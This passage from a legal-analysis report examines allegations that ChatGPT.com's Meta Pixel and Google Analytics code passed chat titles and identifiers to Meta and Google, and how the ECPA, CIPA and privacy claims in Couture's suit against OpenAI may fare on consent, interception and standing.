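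Marketing Privacy is the control most relevant to Couture's claim about Meta. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that the setting allowed sharing by default for two free accounts that WIRED checked, but not for paying users. OpenAI had told users about the sharing in an email dated 30 April. The Madrid team had seen a similar split in April, when only free accounts sent titles to Google. This could mean that OpenAI used one rule to decide where to load several trackers, though WIRED checked a setting and not the traffic.

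Turning the setting off might not have stopped titles from reaching Google. The opt-out applies to sharing for targeted advertising, and OpenAI could treat Google Analytics as a service provider, which would exempt it from the opt-out. No team that captured ChatGPT's traffic has reported testing the setting, so its effect on titles sent to Meta is also unknown.

Temporary Chat kept content from third parties in the UC Davis tests, but OpenAI promises only what the table lists and, in most cases, deletion within 30 days.

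### Promises about advertisers

In February, OpenAI began showing advertisements below ChatGPT's answers to users in the United States. It had previously said it would "never sell" user data, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI updates U.S. privacy policy to formalize data-sharing with advertisers* (2026). The current policy still states that OpenAI doesn't "sell" personal data, with the word in quotation marks, but a promise not to sell data doesn't rule out giving it to Meta without payment. The policy also acknowledges that some state laws class what OpenAI does with marketing partners as targeted advertising or as "sharing" for that purpose.

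When the privacy policy changed, OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson told WIRED that the company still didn't share people's conversations or other private content with advertisers. She said it didn't share conversations with its marketing partners either, but that they might receive "limited identifiers", such as cookie IDs or device IDs.

The promise about advertisers mainly concerns companies that buy space in ChatGPT. If Alder Teas advertised there, it shouldn't learn that someone saw its ad after asking how to sleep with a newborn in the house. Christianson's second promise extends to companies such as Meta that help OpenAI advertise itself. Neither promise mentions suppliers of analytics code, so both could be true even if Google Analytics received the title of every chat.

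The promise about marketing partners fits less well with the evidence on Meta. The Stony Brook team recorded a ChatGPT title going to Meta within three weeks of Christianson's statement. OpenAI may not have counted titles as conversations, or the people who approved the statement may not have known that the site was sending titles to Meta. The second explanation is plausible because Meta's code collects page titles by default and OpenAI removed the trackers that same month.

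MediaPost's *OpenAI To 'Promote' Own Products Via Your Browser Cookies* gives users more reassurance than the updated policy supports. It presents the policy as confirming that ChatGPT conversations remain private, but the sentence it quotes as evidence is an exclusion for content processed for business customers, such as companies using OpenAI's API, and doesn't apply to ordinary users' chats.

Christianson made her statements before Lim or Couture sued, so they aren't replies to the lawsuits. OpenAI "didn't immediately respond" when Harrison Dupré asked about Couture's case, and no later comment to the press on the lawsuits or the traffic studies is known. OpenAI's known response to the allegations is in its court filings.

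### How researchers compared the policies with the traffic

The Madrid researchers read the privacy policies of all four chatbots they tested. They concluded on LeakyLM that the companies disclose third-party cookies for analytics and advertising but "do not clearly state" that conversations reach advertising and tracking services. They attribute the lack of clarity to broad phrases such as "business partners".

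That phrase isn't in OpenAI's US policy of 18 May or its current one, which refer more specifically to "web analytics services" and "marketing partners". The criticism still holds for chat titles, because OpenAI's policies don't explain that ChatGPT writes a chat's topic into the page title or that analytics code reads page titles. A user would have to know both to discover that Google might learn the topic of a chat.

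Jazlan and colleagues also compared policies with traffic for all 20 chatbots they studied. Every company disclosed purposes such as analytics or advertising, but eight described recipients only by category, without naming the third parties seen in the traffic. The researchers don't say which eight. OpenAI's US privacy policy would fit the description because it names no analytics or advertising company, but the cookie policy names Google, Meta and Datadog. For OpenAI, the researchers cite a copy from 26 April of the privacy policy for users outside the United States and Europe. Their comparison therefore doesn't cover the wording on marketing partners that OpenAI added to the US policy four days later.

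There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's wording. The company lists each third-party cookie and how long it lasts. It emailed users about the new marketing practices, explained them in plain language and offered an opt-out. It also says that the cookies vary by region and service, which is consistent with the differences between the captures. No independent team has found ChatGPT sending a full prompt to Meta or Google, so "we do not share your conversations" may be accurate if it refers to the text of a chat. A policy that described every field of every request would also be too long for people to read.

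But a chat title is more than a minor technical field, and OpenAI could have covered it in one sentence. It could also have kept titles away from the trackers. Jazlan and colleagues recommend that chatbot companies leave text derived from prompts out of page titles and remove chat IDs from the addresses that trackers receive. At least one competitor had already taken a similar precaution. The configuration file that the Madrid team found on Claude allowed email addresses to go to Meta but blocked conversation titles.

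## How the allegations have been argued in court

OpenAI has twice asked Judge Marilyn Huff to dismiss Couture's case, arguing both times that Couture had agreed to its privacy policy. Nobody had reported a ruling by early December 2026. The case has therefore not yet resolved whether a company breaks the law by letting Meta or Google receive the title of a chat.

### From the July motion to the November hearing

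A motion to dismiss is a request to end a case early, and the judge ruling on it generally assumes that the facts alleged are true. Huff therefore has to decide whether OpenAI would have broken a law if Couture is right about the facts. She doesn't have to decide whether the Meta Pixel sent chat titles to Meta, so the researchers' traffic captures matter little for now.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
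| 13 May | Couture sues |
| Mid-July | OpenAI moves to dismiss and asks for a hearing on 5 October |
| About 5 August | Couture files an amended complaint |
| 19 August | OpenAI moves to dismiss the amended complaint |
| 2 November | Tentative date for the hearing |

*OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (Drecksler, 2026) summarised the July motion on the 18th. Federal rules let a plaintiff amend a complaint once without permission within 21 days of receiving such a motion. Couture's lawyers, Bursor & Fisher, did so before Huff had ruled, and the new complaint replaced the one OpenAI had asked Huff to dismiss. *Amended US claims filed against OpenAI over alleged wiretapping* (MLex, 2026) reported the amendment on 5 August. OpenAI had 14 days to respond to the new complaint and filed its new motion on the last day.

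The amendment doesn't seem to have changed the main accusation. The sentence that MLex quotes from the new complaint, about OpenAI building Meta's and Google's technology into its website, is almost identical to one in the original. The known additions are about OpenAI's marketing.

Drecksler reported in August that Huff had tentatively set the hearing for 2 November. Under the district's rules, a written opposition is due two weeks before a hearing, so Couture has probably filed one. No outlet has described it, so this section relies on her complaints for her side of the argument. It is unclear whether the hearing took place, since judges in the district can decide a motion on the written filings alone. The motion is most likely still pending.

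An earlier case, *Doe v. Perplexity*, might have given Huff a ruling to follow. Its anonymous plaintiff alleged that trackers gave Meta and Google full access to users' conversations with Perplexity's search engine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In* notes that many of the claims depended on whether users had given adequate consent. But the plaintiff dropped the case on 1 May, a month after filing it, before any judge had considered whether the tracking was legal. PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026) reports that the defendants had not yet filed an answer and that the dismissal was without prejudice, so the plaintiff can sue again.

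### What each claim requires

Couture's four claims rest on the same events but require different facts.

| Claim | What she must show | Whose consent defeats it | On whose behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECPA | Someone intentionally used a device to acquire the contents of a communication during transmission | Any one party's, unless the purpose was criminal or tortious | All affected users |
| CIPA section 631 | Meta or Google read, or tried to learn, the contents or meaning of a communication in transit, and OpenAI helped | All parties' | California residents who used the site in California |
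| CIPA section 632 | Someone used a device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication | All parties' | California residents who used the site in California |
| Invasion of privacy | She reasonably expected privacy, and the intrusion was serious or highly offensive | Hers | All affected users |

The ECPA claim matters most to people outside California, because it is their only claim with a fixed minimum payment. If Huff dismissed it, a ChatGPT user in Ohio would be left with a privacy claim under California law and would have to prove the amount of damages the intrusion caused.

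The ECPA allows a court to award $100 for each day of violation or $10,000, whichever is greater, so the daily rate matters only after 100 days. Under CIPA, a plaintiff can recover $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater, and doesn't need to have lost anything.

If a million Californians each proved one CIPA violation, OpenAI would owe $5 billion. That number of people is hypothetical, since Bursor & Fisher estimates "millions" of class members nationally and gives no figure for California. The total would also depend on how violations are counted. Someone with 40 leaked titles might be owed $5,000 if they count as one violation, or $200,000 if each title counts separately. Judges can decline to award ECPA damages, and they can reduce totals that are wildly out of proportion to the harm. Couture also wants punitive damages and an order to stop the conduct.

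Section 632 looks like the weaker of the two CIPA claims. Section 631 expressly covers anyone who "aids" a wiretapper, which fits a case where the alleged listeners were Meta and Google but the only defendant is OpenAI. Section 632 has no such wording, and the plaintiffs' lawyers never quite explain in the complaint why it makes OpenAI liable for the alleged eavesdropping or recording by Meta and Google.

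They must also show that the chats were "confidential", meaning that the circumstances suggested someone wanted them kept between the parties. Federal judges in California often presume that online messages don't meet this test, because the recipient can easily store and share them. Every ChatGPT user can see that OpenAI stores old chats, so Couture's better argument is that she expected OpenAI to store her questions but not share them.

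### Chat titles and the contents of a communication

The ECPA and section 631 claims both fail if Meta and Google received only technical details about a chat, not its contents. The ECPA's definition of contents includes a communication's meaning, and judges usually apply the same test to section 631.

The most important precedent is *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (Ikuta, 2014), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Huff. When Facebook users clicked on an advertisement or a game, their browsers sent the advertiser or game company a "referer header" containing their Facebook ID and the address of the page they had come from. The users argued that an advertiser could learn a great deal from the two together. The court ruled that neither was contents, because it distinguished the message a person means to convey from "record information", such as a name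 or address, which is generated while the message is being sent. Dorsey & Whitney's *The Uphill Climb Continues for Privacy Class Act* (2014) quotes the court's explanation that the header only identified the user and the page, and was "not a search term or similar communication made by the user".

That phrase does not rule out Couture's argument. The court added that a URL containing a user's search term could, in some circumstances, reveal the contents of a communication. A filing in another case against Facebook, *In re Facebook Internet Tracking Litigation* (2014), quotes this part of the ruling to show that URLs can count as contents.

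The ruling also distinguished an earlier case, *In re Pharmatrak*, in which outside companies had obtained personal details that people typed into forms on websites. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Disclosing Unique User IDs In URLs Doesn't Violate ECPA* describes this as the difference between information that users communicated to a site and information that merely identified them.

By this standard, most of the data Couture lists isn't contents:

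- **Facebook ID:** *Zynga* covers it directly. The ID shows who asked a question but not what the question was.
- **Conversation URL:** A ChatGPT address contains only an ID for the chat, so it resembles the page addresses in *Zynga* more than a search term.
- **Hashed email:** This is harder to classify, because the user typed the address into a form. But it still serves mainly to identify the user.
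- **Chat title:** This is the closest to a search term, since "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" tells Meta almost exactly what the user wanted to know.

OpenAI could reply that its own software, not the user, wrote the title during the exchange, and *Zynga* excludes some information generated that way. That argument is probably too broad, because the ECPA's definition of contents covers information *concerning* the substance of a communication, which fits a summary well. If a patient phones a clinic and the receptionist writes "asked about epilepsy drugs" on a notepad, the note reveals what the patient said even though the receptionist chose the words.

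The argument is much stronger for a vague title like "Workplace Advice" than for one like "Disclosing Epilepsy at Work," which conveys the substance of the chat. Whether Meta received contents could therefore vary from chat to chat, and nobody outside the case knows what Couture's titles were. This variation could also make the case harder to run as a class action, because a court might have to examine millions of titles.

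It is unclear whether OpenAI has raised any of this. Press summaries of its motions mention consent and how ordinary the tracking tools are, but the motions may contain other arguments.

### Whether anyone took the title in transit

The Ninth Circuit has long read the ECPA to require that a communication be intercepted while it is being transmitted. Someone who copies an email from a server a week later may break another law, but hasn't intercepted the email. Section 631 similarly covers messages in transit or "being sent from, or received at" a place in California.

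Bursor & Fisher pleads this point repeatedly, writing that the disclosures happened "in real time", that the request to Meta was "simultaneous" with the question, and that the code duplicated each communication. Those statements might be enough for now, because Huff has to accept plausible facts. But the delay before a title appears is a problem for Couture, because the question has already arrived by the time the Pixel can read the title.

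In June, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín let a CIPA claim proceed against the online pharmacy Express Scripts over its use of the Meta Pixel. According to Bloomberg Law's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026), the plaintiff said Meta had learned the contents of his communications before Express Scripts did. Couture can't plausibly say the same about a title, because OpenAI wrote it.

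The plaintiff could make a better argument by focusing on what OpenAI sends to users. OpenAI sends the chat's title to the user's browser as part of its response, so if Meta's script reads the title as it arrives, Meta has arguably intercepted a message from OpenAI to the user. The complaint's reference to communications "to/from" users leaves room for this theory, although the lawyers don't develop it.

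OpenAI could argue that a title on a browser tab has already arrived. The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction under a different law, the Stored Communications Act, in its 2020 ruling on Facebook's tracking. LexPlug's case summary, *Perrin Davis v. Facebook, Inc*, explains that the court treated the address in a browser's toolbar as a convenience for the user, not as part of the request sent to the website. A judge might treat a tab title the same way, though the question there was whether the address was in electronic storage, not whether Facebook had intercepted anything.

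Reopened chats raise the issue differently. The Stony Brook researchers found that tracking scripts sent a title again when a user moved from one chat to another. The original conversation might be a month old, but the browser has just requested the chat and OpenAI has just sent it, so Couture could describe the title as part of this new exchange.

Some judges have adopted a stricter reading of section 631, under which it applies only to someone who reads or tries to learn the contents of a message "while" the message is in transit. If Meta's servers analysed a title a second after receiving it, that might not count as reading it in transit. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that Meta "immediately views" what it receives, but their screenshots can't show when Meta's computers processed it.

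### OpenAI as a party to the chat

The ECPA lets a party to a communication record it or allow someone else to do so, while California's CIPA requires everyone's consent to record a confidential call. If the owner of Alder Teas records a confidential phone call with a customer, she needs his permission under CIPA but not under the ECPA.

ChatGPT's users communicate with OpenAI, so OpenAI is a party to their chats. If it chose to install the Pixel, it presumably consented to Meta receiving what the Pixel collects. That consent would ordinarily defeat the ECPA claim even if Couture did not consent.

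Couture's complaint cites the Ninth Circuit's 2020 Facebook ruling. In that case, Facebook's code on other companies' websites made visitors' browsers send Facebook a copy of the request they were sending to the site. Facebook argued that it was a party to the communication because it had received a request of its own. The court disagreed. According to LexPlug's summary, the court reasoned that duplicating a request without the user's knowledge doesn't make the recipient a party, and that the wiretap laws exist partly to protect people from "unseen auditors".

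This makes it difficult to argue that Meta or Google was a party to anyone's ChatGPT conversation. But the defendant in that case was the tracking company, and here it is the website's owner. Showing that Meta was not a party isn't enough for Couture's ECPA claim, because OpenAI was a party and could consent to the alleged interception.

The ruling helps her more under section 631. OpenAI can't eavesdrop on its own conversation, but it can help someone else eavesdrop, which is what she alleges. That distinction doesn't always prevent dismissal. In *Ramos v. Gap*, a customer sued the clothing company over a third-party pixel in its marketing emails. The judge held that Gap was a party to the communications and dismissed the section 631 claim without letting the customer amend it again, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses CIPA Suit Alleging Use of Email Marketing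 Pixels* (2025).

Much may depend on whether Huff treats Google as an extension of OpenAI's website. Judges in California disagree about when a company that supplies analytics tools counts as one. Some say it does, much like a tape recorder the website's owner uses, provided that it doesn't use the data for itself. Others ask only whether it *could*. OpenAI can make a reasonable case that Google Analytics was an extension of its website, but that would be harder to argue for the Meta Pixel, which supplies data to an advertising business.

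In August, Judge Eumi Lee refused to dismiss claims that Otter.ai, which transcribes meetings, was itself an eavesdropper under CIPA. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, suggests that the decision offers clues for the ChatGPT and Grok cases. But Otter's software listens to people talking to one another, whereas ChatGPT users are talking to ChatGPT itself. The ruling is therefore more useful for assessing Meta's and Google's roles than OpenAI's.

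### The exclusion for a criminal or tortious purpose

A party loses the ECPA's protection if it intercepts a communication "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". (A tort is a wrong that a person can sue over, such as an invasion of privacy.) If the owner of Alder Teas recorded her customer to blackmail him, being on the call would not protect her.

Bursor & Fisher argues that OpenAI's purpose was to violate CIPA and invade users' privacy. Couture's other claims allege those same wrongs based on the same transmissions, which is a problem under *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), a case about a reporter's hidden camera. The Ninth Circuit held that the exclusion applies only when someone records in order to commit a further wrong, beyond the recording itself.

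The lawyers respond by quoting *Brown v. Google*, a 2021 decision in which a federal trial judge in California held that adding a person's data to an existing profile was a "further use" that could satisfy the exclusion. They argue that the interception happens when the Pixel collects the title, and that the further wrong happens when Meta attaches the title to a profile and sells advertising based on it.

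That reasoning fits *Brown* better than it fits this case. In *Brown*, the defendant was Google, which both collected the data and added it to its own profiles. Here, the defendant is OpenAI, but Meta and Google allegedly did the profiling. The lawyers would have to show that OpenAI installed the code *so that* Meta and Google could misuse the data. The available facts are also consistent with OpenAI wanting to know whether its advertisements were bringing in customers.

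Plaintiffs who sue over hospital and pharmacy websites often have an easier argument to make. They can argue that the further wrong was a violation of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which makes some disclosures of patients' information a crime. HIPAA covers healthcare providers and insurers, but it generally doesn't bind a chatbot company when members of the public ask about their health.

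Even that kind of case can fail. In July, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed an ECPA claim against the insurer Blue Shield of California, which had put Google Analytics and the Meta Pixel on its website, but she allowed the plaintiffs to amend. According to MLex's *Federal Wiretap Act claim against Blue Shield dismissed by US federal judge* (2026), she dismissed the claim even though she found that disclosing identifiable medical information could be highly offensive. The party exception is probably the most serious objection to Couture's ECPA claim.

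### What Couture agreed to

OpenAI's consent argument could end the case, because all four claims fail if Couture consented. In July, its lawyers argued that anyone who types a prompt or creates an account is on notice of the company's terms and privacy policy. Marketing Edge's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Privacy Suit as Trust Battle Intensifies* (2026) quotes them as writing that Couture "consented that information about her use of ChatGPT, including her query topics" would go to third parties.

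In its July motion, OpenAI argues that Couture consented by typing prompts "and/or" creating an account. This wording helps OpenAI because her original complaint never states that she had an account. If she didn't have one, the consent argument depends on whether the chat page itself gave her notice of OpenAI's terms.

OpenAI's lawyers went further in the August motion, arguing that the plaintiff had agreed three times, as a user of ChatGPT, Facebook and Google, because all three companies' terms disclose their data practices. MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026) also reports that the lawyers objected to the lawsuit presenting "ubiquitous" analytics and marketing tools as eavesdropping devices.

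The widespread use of these tracking tools isn't a defence to wiretapping, but it is relevant to whether Couture could reasonably have expected privacy and whether the tracking was offensive. Most people know that websites track them. But the tools are everywhere on sites where a page title names a product or an article, and a person could know about that tracking without suspecting that a chatbot would turn their question into a page title that Meta could read.

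Couture's lawyers state that she didn't know about the alleged data sharing and never consented to it. They can counter OpenAI's argument by saying that she never agreed to the policy or that the policy doesn't cover what OpenAI did.

Couture's better argument is probably about what the policy covers. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that judges should ask whether a reasonable user who read a company's disclosures would have understood that they were agreeing to the particular practice. That user isn't a lawyer and doesn't have to piece together several documents. OpenAI's policy says prompts may go to vendors and service providers, but Meta seems to be a marketing partner, and OpenAI tells users it doesn't share conversations with marketing partners. Couture can argue that a reasonable reader would have concluded that Meta would not learn what she had asked. The wording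 on marketing partners also came too late to cover most of the period she is suing over.

Facebook's and Google's terms have a similar weakness. They tell users that other websites send the companies information about visits, but disclosing that someone asked a question about bankruptcy is different from disclosing that they visited ChatGPT.com.

Judges sometimes decline to decide at the pleading stage whether users consented. In June, a federal judge in Oakland let ECPA and privacy claims over data collection in Chrome proceed because Google had not shown at that stage that users had consented, as Mealey's' *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google* (2026) reports. A defendant can also win early on consent. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that in September a judge dismissed claims that Meta had secretly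 captured biometric data from users' voices, after finding that the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his personal data when he signed up. That case concerned a company's own use of data, so it is only a partial guide to cases about data that a company lets others collect.

### The ruling on Grok's terms

Whether Couture agreed to OpenAI's policy depends partly on what the company's screens looked like. Judge Beth Labson Freeman examined the same question in a case about another chatbot on 13 August, six days before OpenAI filed its second motion.

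In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, Grok user Austin Skaggs alleges that xAI shared his chats with Google, Meta and TikTok. He sued on 14 May, one day after Couture, under the same laws. xAI asked Freeman to move the case to Texas because its terms of service require users to sue there. She refused because Skaggs had not received clear enough notice of the terms to be bound by them.

PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026) describes the two screens. The sign-up page had a black background and four buttons for creating an account. Below the buttons were a line for existing users, an empty space, and a grey sentence saying that anyone who continued agreed to the terms. The links were white. Freeman reasoned that a new user would pick a button, or stop at the line for existing users, and never reach the sentence at the bottom.

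The notice on the chat page told users that they agreed to the terms "by messaging Grok". xAI said the notice was directly below the box where people type, but Freeman wrote, "Nothing is directly beneath the query box except a lot of empty space." The notice's links weren't underlined, unlike those on the sign-up page. *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026) calls xAI's design clearly deficient under current Ninth Circuit law but easy to fix, for instance by putting the notice above the buttons or asking for a second click.

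The ruling gives Couture a way to challenge the "and/or" in OpenAI's argument. If OpenAI relies on a notice on its chat page, Huff could ask where the notice was, how large it was and whether its links looked like links. But Freeman's decision doesn't bind Huff, and it depended on the layout of Grok's pages. Freeman had to distinguish five earlier cases in which courts had upheld similar terms. She noted that there is no checklist for website designers and that small differences in design can change the result, so Huff could easily find OpenAI's screens adequate.

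OpenAI can also use part of her order. Judges consider whether the situation should have led a user to expect terms, and Freeman sided with xAI on this. Skaggs had chosen to create an account when he didn't need one, and he had used Grok repeatedly in 2025 and 2026 for sensitive questions, such as those about health and investments. She thought a reasonable person doing that would expect a continuing relationship with the company, governed by terms. Couture describes her use of ChatGPT in nearly the same words.

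Freeman decided only where the case should be heard and did not consider whether xAI had broken any privacy law. Agreeing to a clause about where to sue also differs from consenting to share data, because a clearly displayed link can bind users to a Texas court without telling them that Meta will learn the topics of their chats.

### OpenAI's marketing in the amended complaint

In her amended complaint, Couture uses OpenAI's own publications to explain why people trust ChatGPT with private matters. According to Drecksler, the complaint cites a January report in which OpenAI called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult each day, and a June report in which OpenAI said 200 million people ask it about their finances each month. Couture alleges that OpenAI encourages users to tell the chatbot things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a close friend.

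This material matters most to the privacy claim and the section 632 claim. To win on privacy, Couture must show that the intrusion was highly offensive, and leaking a question about football would not meet that standard. If OpenAI invited people to discuss their illnesses, she can more easily argue that she reasonably expected confidentiality and that the breach was serious. The Ninth Circuit's 2020 Facebook ruling also helps her, because the court revived privacy claims over the collection of browsing history, which can be less revealing than a list of questions.

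OpenAI replied that its policies tell users their prompts may go to vendors and service providers, with no exception for health or budgeting. This seems to be a correct reading of the policy, but it only partly answers her argument. Marketing can affect how a reasonable user understands a policy, and someone who has read that ChatGPT is a healthcare ally may take "service providers" to mean only the companies that keep it running.

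The marketing doesn't fix the ECPA claim's main weakness, which is that OpenAI was a party to the chats, however sensitive they were. It may also hurt Couture on the question of notice. In Freeman's view, the sensitivity of Skaggs' questions was a reason for him to expect terms and conditions, so stressing how private Couture's questions were could help OpenAI argue that she should have looked for the terms.

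### The Gemini dismissal and Couture's own chats

Couture must also show that she was personally affected. A July ruling about Google's Gemini shows how a privacy suit can fail on this point before a judge considers the wiretap laws.

In *Thele v. Google*, two users alleged that Google had turned Gemini on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, and that it could have gathered financial, medical and employment information from their messages. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reports that Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case because they hadn't shown that Gemini harmed them. Wen (2026) quotes Wise's finding that they did not identify "what – if any – personal data Gemini actually accessed or used". A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury, and the users' allegations about what Gemini *could* do didn't establish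 one. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that Wise let the users file a more specific complaint.

Couture's original complaint alleges that ChatGPT.com sent titles and identifiers, names the companies that received them, and reproduces the requests, so her lawyers don't have to rely on what the Pixel can do.

But those requests came from the Super Bowl chat, which probably wasn't Couture's, and her lawyers describe her own chats only in general terms. OpenAI could argue that this leaves the same gap as in *Thele*, since nobody has identified a title of hers that Meta or Google received. Couture could reply that the site treated all users alike, so her titles must have been sent too. Huff could reasonably accept that at this stage, while Couture has no access to OpenAI's records. Her lawyers could have made the argument much harder to challenge by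 describing one or two of her titles without quoting them, for example by saying that a title named a medical condition. The published accounts of the amended complaint don't mention any such description.

*Thele* is a bigger problem for Couture's request for a court order. Wise held that the users couldn't seek one because they faced no "real or immediate threat" and could remove any risk by turning Gemini off. Couture's lawyers allege a continuing threat, but the Stony Brook researchers found that OpenAI had removed the trackers that collected chat titles. OpenAI also lets users opt out of data sharing for targeted advertising. Huff may not consider the researchers' finding when she rules on the motion to dismiss. If the case continues, OpenAI can bring its own evidence that the practice has stopped, which would weaken the request for an order but leave the claims for damages in place.
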